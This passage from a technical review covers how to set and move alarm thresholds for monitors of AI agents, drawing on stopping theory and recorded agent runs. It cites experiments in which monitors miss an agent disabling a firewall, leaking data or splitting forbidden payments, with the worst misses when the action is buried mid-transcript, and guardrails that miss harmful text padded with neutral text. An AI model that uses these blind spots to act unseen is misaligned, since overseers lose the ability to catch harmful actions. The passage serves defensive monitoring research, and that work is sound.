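At a hazard of 0.1%, this probability is 1% by step 10, 9.5% by step 100 and 18% by step 200. With the early scores from the table (μ = 0 and d = 1), the one-step threshold falls from 2.8 at step 10 to 0.4 at step 100 and −0.3 at step 200. At step 200 alone, 62% of benign runs would raise an alarm.

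This large drop is right for a monitor that looks at the run for the first time at step 200. A monitor that has scored every step knows more. If a problem keeps raising the scores once it has started, 199 ordinary scores are strong evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The monitor can include them by updating the odds at each step:

new odds = [(old odds + h)/(1 − h)] × q(x)/p(x)

If every score so far has equaled the benign average of 0, the chance that something is wrong settles at about 0.25% just before each new score. The best one-step threshold is then 4.2 at both step 10 and step 200.

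Some misconduct, such as a single command that leaks a file, affects the score only at the step where it happens. Here the relevant prior is the chance of misconduct at the current step, which is 0.1% throughout, so the threshold stays at 5.1. A growing chance of trouble therefore lowers the threshold only if earlier scores could not have revealed the trouble but later ones can. For instance, an agent might misread its instructions at step 5 and show no sign of it until it hands in its work.

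### Waiting for another step

The one-step rule assumes that the monitor cannot wait, but in a real run it can stay silent until the next score arrives and decide then. Whether to wait depends on how informative the next score is likely to be, how much harm the delay could do and how many chances to decide remain. *CC-AOS* (2026) explains that with a finite deadline, the best decision depends on the stage, because the value of another observation changes with the time left.

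The standard way to find the best rule is backward induction. It starts at the last step, where waiting is impossible, and calculates the loss from the best decision at every level of belief. One step earlier, it compares the loss from acting now with the expected loss from waiting and then making that best decision. Repeating this back to step 1 gives a threshold for every step.

Two small examples give opposite results. In both, a bad run is bad from the start, and each step raises a flag with probability 2/3 in a bad run and 1/3 in a benign one.

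In the first example, the monitor must classify the run as bad or benign by the end. The penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.02 for each further step. Suppose one step is left and the monitor's estimated probability that the run is bad is between 1/3 and 2/3. After one more step, its best verdict would follow the flag, which is wrong one time in three, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.333 + 0.02, or 0.353. The expected penalty for classifying the run as bad immediately is 1 minus the estimated probability, so this is better than waiting if that probability is above 65%.

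In the second example, an alarm stops the agent, and the monitor gives no verdict at the end. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and a bad run does 0.5 of harm at every step it takes. With one step left, an alarm is worthwhile if 1 minus the belief is less than half the belief, so the belief must be above 67%. With more steps left, an alarm prevents more harm.

| Steps left | Belief needed to classify the run as bad | Belief needed to stop the agent |
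|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 40% |
| 3 | 79% | 44% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | No alarm, since no harm is left to prevent |

The threshold for a verdict falls because there is less time to gather evidence, while the threshold for stopping the agent rises because there is less harm to prevent. In the second example, the option to wait also raises the threshold. With four steps left, a monitor that had to choose between stopping the agent now and never stopping it should stop it at a belief of 33%. Since the monitor can wait for another flag, it should not stop the agent until its belief reaches 40%.

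### Uncertain deadlines

An agent's run often has no fixed length. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied decisions with a random deadline. Their model comes from neuroscience and describes a person or animal deciding which of two sources produced a series of observations. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for each step of delay, and m for running out of time. With no deadline, the best rule has two constant thresholds on the belief about the source, as in Wald's test.

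Frazier and Yu proved that, with a deadline, these thresholds move towards each other or stay where they are. The proof compares the expected loss from waiting at one step with the expected loss from waiting at the next, for the same belief. The deadline is at least as close at the later step, so waiting is no more attractive than before, and the range of beliefs for which waiting is the better choice cannot grow.

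In the simulations, each observation had a 0.55 probability of being a 1 if it came from one source and 0.45 if it came from the other, and the deadline came after 40 steps on average. The thresholds narrowed sooner when the penalty for missing the deadline was larger, and when the deadline was less certain, because it might arrive early. Late answers were less accurate, as expected from a rule that accepts weaker evidence when time is short.

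The proof relies on two conditions that an agent monitor may not meet. One is that the chance of the deadline arriving soon never falls as time passes without it arriving. This is true of a fixed limit and many common distributions. But if some tasks take about 10 steps and the rest about 200, then passing step 20 means the end is probably a long way off, and it can help to become more patient again.

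If a run has the same chance of ending after every step, the future looks the same at each step, so the best thresholds are constant. The range for waiting therefore need not disappear, even though the deadline is certain to arrive. Frazier and Yu state that it eventually must, but their argument assumes that the chance of the deadline arriving at the next step approaches 1, and here that chance never changes.

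The other condition is that m is at least 0.5, so running out of time is never better than guessing. Frazier and Yu note that if m is smaller, the range of beliefs at which waiting is the best choice may widen over time. Most agent monitors are closer to this exception, because a monitor that raises no alarm during a benign run has made the right decision and there is no reason to penalise it for running out of time.

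### Thresholds learned by backward induction

Backward induction requires the exact likelihood ratios and the expected cost of waiting, and developers rarely know either. Ebihara and colleagues built a method called FIRMBOUND that estimates both from recorded sequences. A neural network first learns the likelihood ratios. A regression then learns the cost of waiting at each step, starting from the last. If a wrong classification costs L and each observation costs c, the two quantities that FIRMBOUND compares are

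cost of stopping at t = L × (1 − probability of the most likely class)

cost of waiting at t = c + expected value of the smaller of the two costs at t + 1

At the last step T, the only loss to consider is the loss from stopping. During a new sequence, the system stops as soon as the loss from stopping is no greater than the loss from waiting, without repeating the backward calculation.

Ebihara and colleagues ran their experiments on classifying simulated data, videos and other sensor readings, so the results are evidence about stopping rules in general and not about agents. The largest gain over constant thresholds came on simulated sequences of 50 steps in which the evidence swung back and forth before settling. With a constant threshold, the classifier decides too early on such data if the threshold is low and too late if it is high. On real data, which included videos of attempts to fool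 a face-recognition system and of people performing actions, the trade-off between speed and accuracy improved in only some cases. Ebihara and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to evidence that grew steadily, which left little for a moving threshold to correct.

FIRMBOUND made decision times more consistent on all seven datasets. At the same average decision time, their variance fell from 2.87 to 1.97 on the face-recognition videos, but only from 199 to 195 on one of the action datasets. Ebihara and colleagues also tried thresholds that tapered to zero along a chosen curve. These did no better than FIRMBOUND, so a falling threshold has no particular advantage if its shape doesn't come from the costs and the data.

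The method needs a fair amount of data. The error rate barely changed when the training set was cut from 60,000 simulated sequences to 6,000, but it rose considerably with 600. A developer who wants a different balance of speed and accuracy has to refit the thresholds with a new c. *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out that FIRMBOUND minimises a weighted sum of errors and delay and doesn't directly target a chosen detection rate.

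In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested FIRMBOUND on predicting task failure in conversations and language-model agents. They compared it with a rule that uses the same failure predictor but raises an alarm when the predicted probability passes a constant cutoff. They scored both by hypervolume, which is higher when a rule achieves better trade-offs between accuracy and early alarms across a range of settings.

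| Dataset | Constant cutoff | FIRMBOUND |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support conversations | 0.694 | 0.669 |
| Appointment booking (BETOLD) | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Conversations asking for donations | 0.675 | 0.609 |
| Agents using apps (AppWorld) | 0.712 | 0.701 |
| Agents in a text-based household (ALFWorld) | 0.887 | 0.869 |

The constant cutoff was ahead on all five, although the 90% intervals overlap for AppWorld and, barely, for appointment booking. This is consistent with the theory, because backward induction gives the best rule only if its inputs are right. FIRMBOUND assumes that the monitor's current number contains all the past information that helps predict what comes next, but a learned failure probability may leave some of it out. FIRMBOUND also minimises a cost that differs from hypervolume.

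The scarcity and late arrival of evidence may also have made the problem harder. Three language models read complete failed runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. They rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. If the decisive turn comes late and without warning, earlier scores are of little use for predicting whether waiting will help. The results suggest that, at least for task failure, a theoretically optimal moving threshold can perform worse than a constant one when a developer has to estimate it.

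### Moving limits in process control

Factory engineers have long moved alarm limits for a simpler reason, which is that the statistic they monitor behaves differently at the start. One common statistic is the exponentially weighted moving average:

Z_t = w · x_t + (1 − w) · Z_{t−1}

The weight w sets how much the latest score counts, and Z usually starts at the normal mean. If the scores are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula in Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, gives the standard deviation of Z_t as

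√{ [w/(2 − w)] × [1 − (1 − w)^(2t)] }

Because Z starts at a fixed value, it can't move far in the first few steps. With w = 0.05 and a limit of three standard deviations, the exact limit is 0.15 at step 1, 0.38 at step 10 and 0.48 in the long run. Engineers usually apply the long-run limit from the start, which delays the detection of early problems. If every score from step 1 is 2, Z passes the exact limit at step 3 but doesn't pass 0.48 until step 6.

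The statistician Steiner calculated average detection times and found that exact limits are much more sensitive to early shifts than constant limits, especially when w is small. With a larger w, the exact limit approaches its constant value so quickly that using it makes less difference. Lucas and Saccucci give an example with w = 0.25 and a process that is off target from the start. The constant limit raises an alarm at the sixth observation, and the exact limit would too. When Lucas and Saccucci instead started the average halfway to the limit, the alarm came at the third observation. This head start also makes an early false alarm more likely when the process is normal.

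The exact limit for Z rises over time because Z varies least at the start. The bound on a plain average of scores falls instead (see the previous section), so a developer who switches between the two kinds of average would also have to switch between a rising and a falling threshold.

Dynamic probability control limits address a more general problem. They hold the conditional false-alarm rate constant, meaning that a benign run which has raised no alarm so far always has the same chance α of raising one at the next step. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, used them with a CUSUM that checks whether a classifier's predicted probabilities still match what happens. Their procedure works as follows:

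1. At step t, simulate several thousand possible outcomes on the assumption that the predictions are still accurate, and update the CUSUM for each.
2. Set the limit so that a share α of the simulated values is above it.
3. Discard the values above the limit, since those runs would have raised an alarm, and start the next step from random draws among the rest.

The limit accounts for the CUSUM's start at zero. It also adapts to the prediction at each step, because the outcome is less certain when the prediction is 50% than when it is 99%. If the false alarm rate were constant at α = 0.5%, a false alarm would take 200 steps on average. In simulations by Franck and colleagues, the averages ranged from 205 to 234 steps, and they attribute the difference to outcomes that can only be 0 or 1. When the predictions were wrong, the average time to an alarm was 14 to 43 steps.

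A constant conditional rate is useful for an agent monitor because the earlier formula for independent checks, 1 − (1 − α)^K, then gives the exact run false-alarm rate. The formula holds even when scores depend on earlier ones, because α is the false-alarm rate among runs that have passed every earlier check.

A small α, such as 0.05%, requires a very high limit, which is hard to estimate. Franck and colleagues could simulate as many accurate predictions as they liked, but a benign agent's scores are not easy to simulate. A developer who uses recorded benign runs instead needs about 2,000 that reach a given step without an alarm to expect even one score above the limit at that step. The method also does not account for detection or cost. It would hold α constant even if the monitor distinguished benign runs from harmful ones well at step 10 and not at all at step 100.

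A threshold can change during a run without depending on the step number. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) bases the threshold on the time since the CUSUM was last at zero, and estimates it by resampling data from the normal process. An agent monitor built this way would treat a streak of suspicious steps the same at step 20 as at step 200, provided that benign scores have the same distribution at both points.

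### How the changes combine

In a real run, the benign mean, the chance of trouble and the harm from each kind of error may all change together. The early threshold of 2.8 came from a benign mean of 0, a separation of 1, a 1% chance of trouble and a miss that is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose that later in the run the benign mean has risen to 1 and the chance of trouble, given all the earlier scores, is 5%.

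If the agent has nearly finished and can do little more harm, a miss might now be only twice as bad as a false alarm. Then k is 19 × 1/2, or 9.5, and the one-step threshold rises to 3.8. But if the agent's last action is to send a payment that nobody can reverse, a miss might still be ten times as bad, so k is 1.9 and the threshold falls to 2.1. If stopping the agent late in its run also discards twice as much work, a false alarm becomes twice as bad, which adds 0.7 to either threshold.

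Theory therefore supports adjusting the threshold when a developer can estimate how scores, probabilities and costs change during a run, but neither raising nor lowering it is right for every agent.

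## How scores change across steps in recorded runs

Whether a threshold should move during a run depends on how the monitor's scores change and whether it gets better or worse at telling good runs from bad ones. Researchers can measure this by cutting off recorded runs at different points and checking how well the scores up to each point predict the outcome. The studies below concern task failure, not misconduct. Most of them use the agent's own stated confidence as the score, so the alarm goes off when that confidence is below the threshold.

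### Weak prediction until the last step

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answering research questions. The models could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls per run. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online, from a Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, with every tool call. The researchers also computed four measures from token probabilities, including perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own output a low probability.

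Runs with at least 11 steps were cut at every tenth of their length, and the AUROC was computed at each point. At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At the halfway point, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than confidence alone.

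The pattern is weaker in coding. Li and colleagues ran three of the models on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that stated confidence was more informative early on.

| Model and task | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, coding | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
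| Qwen3.5-122B, coding | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, coding | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The wording of the question could explain part of the early weakness. The main prompt was about how likely the next step was to turn up useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. But early prediction was still poor when Li and colleagues gave one model two other prompts about the final answer.

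GLM-5.1, used as an outside monitor, read partial BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor. Probes that read internal activations can also be informative in the first few rounds, so not every monitor has weak early separation.

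### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the early weakness to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence was 60% when it switched to the Nobel Prize clue and 55%, the lowest of the run, when it combined the clues. That combined search led it to the right person, Francis Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%.

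Li and colleagues detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, which averaged 8.5 switches each, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures are probably too low, since the method missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers marked in a sample. On TerminalBench, where commands change files and make it harder to start again, half of the runs contained a switch.

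In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Difficult questions cause more switches, which could have produced this difference, so Li and colleagues also compared questions of similar difficulty, using GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. In each of three difficulty groups, AUROC rose from 0.49–0.57 just before the last switch to 0.74–0.82 five steps later. This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of settling on a path and having nearly finished.

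Once the agent has settled on an answer, its confidence rises in correct runs and falls in incorrect ones. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 percentage points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect runs.

### The effect on a fixed cutoff

Li and colleagues tested two fixed cutoffs, predicting failure when confidence was below 80% or below 90%. Precision is the share of alarms raised on runs that fail. Since 62% of the runs failed, alarms on randomly chosen runs would have a precision of 0.62. The last column is calculated from the other figures and is approximate because those figures are averages over the 15 combinations.

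| Point in the run | Alarm if confidence is below | Precision | Detection rate | Successful runs with an alarm at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 0.68 | 62% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 0.64 | 96% | 88% |
| End | 80% | 0.95 | 46% | 4% |
| End | 90% | 0.88 | 76% | 17% |

A developer who chose the 80% cutoff from completed runs would expect false alarms on about 4% of successful runs. At the halfway point, the same cutoff would stop nearly half of them. A much lower confidence cutoff for the first half would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would then detect few failing runs. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.60 would detect only about 8% of failing runs at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

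Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped below 80% during the run. The other waited until the agent had finished and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, waiting gave higher accuracy for both models and on all three benchmarks. Waiting in effect disables the alarm until the last step, which works for web research because a failed search does no damage and the agent can try again. If the monitor were looking for misconduct, the harm would already have happened by the time the alarm was enabled.

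### When failure becomes visible

An AUROC near 0.6 halfway through a run could mean that the monitor misses signs of trouble, or that there are none yet. Baidya and colleagues had language models rate each turn's relevance to a failure (see the previous section), and the ratings suggest that the second explanation is often right. Few turns were rated highly relevant, and those tended to come late. Three of the five datasets are conversations, but the two sets of agent runs show the same pattern, with the first highly relevant turn coming, on average, 63% of the way through in AppWorld and 69% in ALFWorld.

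The small number of highly relevant turns doesn't by itself explain why the first one comes so late. If these turns were scattered at random, the first would come about halfway through on average in a run with only one, and earlier in a run with more. People who rated 50 of the runs also found this late pattern. But the raters knew that each run had failed, and hindsight may have led them to focus on the visible breakdown rather than an earlier cause. They also saw no successful runs, so the ratings don't show how often an equally worrying turn comes before a success.

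Errors came much earlier in another ALFWorld study, which measured them differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate the remaining distance to the goal, so they could label steps without a judge. In runs that contained an error, the first came 35% of the way through on average for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, the models' stated confidence in the action was still about 85%. Only 10% of these runs went on to succeed for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The agents and definitions differ from those of Baidya and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a run can go wrong well before the transcript contains clear evidence of it.

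*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* labels the steps of a failed run as on track until the key failure step. Labelling every step as a failure would penalise opening the correct page at step 1, which is also how successful runs begin. Even with these fairer labels, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69 across five models and two benchmarks. A classifier based on visible behaviour, such as repeated actions, loops and errors, reached 0.68 to 0.85. The early part of a run therefore contains some evidence of failure that the agent's stated confidence does not reflect.

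Agents are also slow to recognise a hopeless task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, web search, software repair and warehouse management. They showed each model its own run up to each step and asked it either to estimate how much more of its budget, such as tokens or money, it would need or to declare the task impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last 20% of the run. The prompt included the amount used so far, so the late drop may partly reflect a budget that had almost run out.

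Seeing more of a run did not always improve these judgements. On the puzzles, Gemini's score for predicting feasibility was 22 points higher when averaged over all steps than at the first step. On software repair, Qwen3-235B's score was 12.5 points lower by the same comparison.

Stopping a run at the first "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Each check of a successful run had a 2.2% to 6.6% chance of a wrong "impossible". If checks were independent, ten checks would stop 20% to 49% of successful runs. The actual loss was much smaller, probably because many runs were short and the errors clustered in a few runs.

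### Calibration at different steps

A constant threshold is easiest to justify when the score is an accurate probability (see the previous section). Researchers test this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, measure the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. A value of 0 means that average confidence equals the success rate in every group.

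Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured this error while a 7-billion-parameter model worked through 300 school arithmetic problems. The steps were written reasoning, with no actions or environment. With confidence computed from token probabilities, the error rose from 0.186 at step 0 to 0.312 at step 7.

A change in which problems remain can explain most of the rise in error, so the rise need not mean that the model gets worse at judging itself as it reasons. The confidence measure hardly varied, and at step 0 every value was between 0.80 and 0.82. The model solved 63% of all the problems, so a constant confidence of 0.81 would be off by 0.18, close to the error at step 0. At the same confidence, the error of 0.31 at step 7 implies a success rate of about 50% among the problems that took that many steps. Solutions tended to be longer on problems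 that the model got wrong. Few problems reached step 7, and the paper gives their number as 25 in one table and 42 in another.

Lin, Lan and colleagues found a similar drift in agents. In ALFWorld, they asked the agent at each step for the probability that it would complete the task and compared its answers with the success rate of the runs still going.

| Agent | Average gap, steps 1 to 10 | Average gap, steps 41 to 50 |
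|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 points too high | 83 points too high |

Successful runs finish, so the runs still going near the step limit mostly fail. The agents did not lower their estimates of success enough to reflect this. A developer who wants an alarm whenever the true chance of success is below 50% would therefore have to require higher stated confidence late in the run. If the alarm used a risk score instead, its threshold would have to fall.

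Applying one correction to the scores from all steps may not fix the errors at individual steps. On 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, a Qwen model was underconfident by 17 points at step 1 and overconfident by 32 at step 6. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged, because late steps were rare and had little influence on the fit. A threshold that a developer chooses using all steps at once can fit late steps poorly for the same reason.

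### From steps to whole runs

Even if a score is calibrated at every step, multiplying the step probabilities does not necessarily give the probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that must succeed at both of two steps. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent states 50% confidence at each, so the step scores are calibrated and their product is 25%. Suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds.

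The missing information is the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

With both probabilities at one half, this is ¼ + ρ/4, which gives 50% for ρ = 1 and 0% for ρ = −1. For any number of steps, the exact probability that all of them succeed is the product of each step's probability of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In the first coin example, the second step always succeeds if the first does, so the result is ½ × 1. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because few runs get that far without an error.

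The correlation is positive in real runs. For Qwen in ALFWorld, the product of the average step success rates was 0.49 at step 20, while the actual share of runs with no wrong step was 0.62. By step 50, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. A wrong step here is one that takes the agent further from its goal. The agent can sometimes undo it, so neither figure is the chance of completing the task.

When a monitor multiplies step confidences, its score also depends on the run's length. If an agent states 99% confidence at every step, the product falls below 50% at step 69, even if nothing unusual has happened. A fixed threshold on that product therefore partly limits how long the agent may work.

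### Step number, difficulty and surviving runs

In recorded runs, it is hard to tell whether the average score changes because of the step number or because some runs have ended. Suppose a monitor gives benign runs a score of 0.2 at every step on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard tasks. If half the tasks are easy and end by step 10, the average benign score then rises from 0.35 to 0.50, although no run's score has changed. Raising the threshold after step 10 would keep the false-alarm rate down, but it would be adjusting for task difficulty rather than step number, so it could fail on a new mix of tasks.

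This problem is severe in ALFWorld. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A model given only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the agent's stated probability. An alarm on every run still going at step 40 would therefore look like a good failure detector, but it would only be a timeout, and there is no obvious reason why it should detect misconduct.

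Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues measure progress as a share of the run's length. A live monitor can't apply a threshold set for the halfway point, because the run's length isn't known until it ends. Measuring progress this way can also reverse a result. In the HotpotQA runs, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of the run. Two-thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so their first step came a third of the way through, too late to count in the first quarter. The first quarter contained only runs with at least four steps, which failed more often.

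To set a threshold for misconduct, a developer needs the distribution of suspicion scores on benign runs at each step, especially the highest scores, which cause false alarms. None of these studies measured it. Li and colleagues plot average confidence over the last ten steps of correct and incorrect runs, but an average gives little information about the extremes. A correct run also may not be benign, because an agent can reach the right answer by breaking a rule. Developers would need to record the scores of runs that reviewers have checked for misconduct and compare runs on similar tasks at the same step. Experiments that vary only the length of the transcript can then test whether length itself changes the scores.

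## What longer transcripts do to monitors in controlled experiments

In recorded runs, long transcripts tend to come from harder tasks, which hides the effect of length on a monitor's scores. An experimenter can avoid this by showing a monitor the same harmful action twice, once in a short transcript and once with benign work added around it. Two experiments of this kind on agent misconduct have results that seem to conflict. As transcripts grew, monitors in one experiment missed more harmful actions, while monitors in the other rated benign runs as more suspicious.

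### More misses in long coding transcripts

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to monitor coding agents. Transcripts of such agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (word fragments), while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went above 100,000. In the main test, the agent disables a firewall in a transcript that also contains ordinary, unrelated coding sessions. When 800,000 tokens of ordinary work came first, the three models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. All three also missed more in long transcripts in a second test, which used more obvious actions, such as a command that sends the user's data to an outside address.

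Detection was worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the firewall cases. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. If a monitor reads the transcript after every step, each action is at the end when the monitor first reads it, so the weakness in the middle mainly affects reviews of finished runs.

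The monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts. Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate more precisely than that or adjust the monitors for transcript length. Their results show how much detection falls on long transcripts under a fixed rule, but not how much of that loss a different rule for long transcripts would have prevented.

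Not every test has found such a decline. Anthropic's test of its Claude Code classifier, described earlier, found no change with session length.

### High suspicion of benign payment runs

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They created four kinds of violation: a payment to a slightly wrong address, a payment to the wrong person, a forbidden large payment made in parts, and spending from the wrong budget. They paired each harmful run with a benign run that differed only in the violation. Extra email and file searches lengthened the runs, which were grouped into six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families read whole runs and rated how suspicious each one was from 1 to 5.

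The main measure was the suspicion gap:

Δ = average score of harmful runs − average score of benign runs

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues also report that monitors scored benign runs higher than harmful ones when runs exceeded 30,000 tokens. The gap shrank most clearly for wrong addresses and split payments. For the other two violations, it was small at every length, so it had little room to shrink.

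However, the padding changed the content of the runs as well as their length. In the wrong-address runs, added material made up 10% of the tokens in the 20,000–30,000 group but 47% in the next group up. Between the same two groups, the paper's measure of how much tool use differed from the original runs rose from 0.18 to 0.91. Runs above 30,000 tokens therefore also contained many more searches that the task did not need, which could look odd in a transcript of any length.

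The split-payment runs are better evidence for an effect of length, because added material stayed between 6% and 10% of the tokens and the mix of tools hardly changed. But some models refused to judge them. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every run below 40,000 tokens and 87% of those above 50,000.

### Can both results be right?

The two experiments used different models, tasks, padding and questions, and the longest transcripts in one were more than ten times as long as most in the other. A monitor that can't find the decisive evidence still has to answer. It will probably answer "no" if its prompt has been tuned to avoid false alarms, but it may give a 4 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Yang and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that models that lose track of a long run fall back on high suspicion or refuse.

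If that is right, both groups of monitors lost some of their ability to tell harmful runs from benign ones, but they gave different answers when unsure. A developer who looked only at the errors would conclude that long transcripts need a lower threshold if the monitor missed more harmful runs, or a higher one if it raised more false alarms.

### Level shift or loss of separation

A new threshold can correct a level shift, in which length moves the scores of benign and harmful runs by the same amount, but not a loss of separation, in which the two groups of scores overlap more. The formula for the best threshold at a single step represents the level by the benign mean μ and the separation by the distance d.

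Detection rates alone can't distinguish the two. In an invented example, a monitor's scores are normally distributed with the same variance in benign and harmful runs, and its detection rate falls from 90% to 40% on long transcripts.

| | Short transcripts | Long, after a level shift | Long, after a loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the original threshold | 90% | 40% | 40% |
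| False alarms at the original threshold | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| False alarms once a new threshold restores 90% detection | 2% | 2% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold fully corrects the level shift, but after the loss of separation it would flag 30% of benign runs. A few hundred clean long transcripts would be enough to distinguish the two cases. At its original threshold, the monitor would flag about six out of 300 after the loss of separation and almost certainly none after the level shift. The 2% bound in Martin and Roger's experiment is consistent with both.

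The suspicion gap is more informative, because a level shift leaves it unchanged unless scores reach the top of the scale. Below that limit, a gap near zero points to a loss of separation. On a five-point scale, if length adds 2 points to a benign run at 2 and a harmful run at 4, they end up at 4 and 5, and the gap halves. If it adds 3 points, both score 5 and no threshold can separate them. A finer scale might have kept their scores different.

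Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tests changes to the prompt instead of transcript length, and measures their effects on the level of the scores and the ranking of runs separately. Three models scored 1,094 coding-agent runs from 1 to 10 for problems such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions. With the full prompt, their scores differed from the reference scores by 0.98 points on average. Removing the description of what each score means added 0.08 points to this error but left the ranking practically unchanged. Removing the instruction to reason in writing added 0.25 points and also made the ranking worse. The result for the score description is partly circular, since the reference scores came from the same description. Still, it shows that editing a prompt can make an old threshold wrong without making the monitor worse at ranking runs.

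Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that language-model monitors reject more correct plans when each review covers more planned actions. To test whether a new threshold could correct this, they had six models score plans with and without a wrong action. On retail tasks, AUROC fell for all six models between two-action and eight-action reviews, meaning their scores separated correct from incorrect plans less well. On AppWorld, they detected no change in AUROC for five of the six, which fits a shift in the overall level of the scores. Even on AppWorld, resetting the threshold closed at most half of the gap to single-action reviews.

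### Harmful text in long documents

The most detailed measurements of how padding affects detection come from tests of safety guardrails, which are classifiers that check user messages and model replies but don't monitor agents. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful and harmless passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guardrail configurations, the share of harmful passages detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless passages passed as safe fell by only 1.3 points.

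Only one class got worse, but this may not be purely a loss of separation. Scores probably fell for harmless text too, since false alarms became rarer in long documents for most of the guardrails. A lower score doesn't cause an error on a harmless passage, because the passage is already below the threshold and stays there. The last column below roughly estimates how much a lower threshold could recover, assuming normal scores with equal variance.

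| Guardrail | Harmful text detected, 256 words | Harmful text detected, 32,768 words | False alarms, short → long | Estimated detection in long text at the original false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
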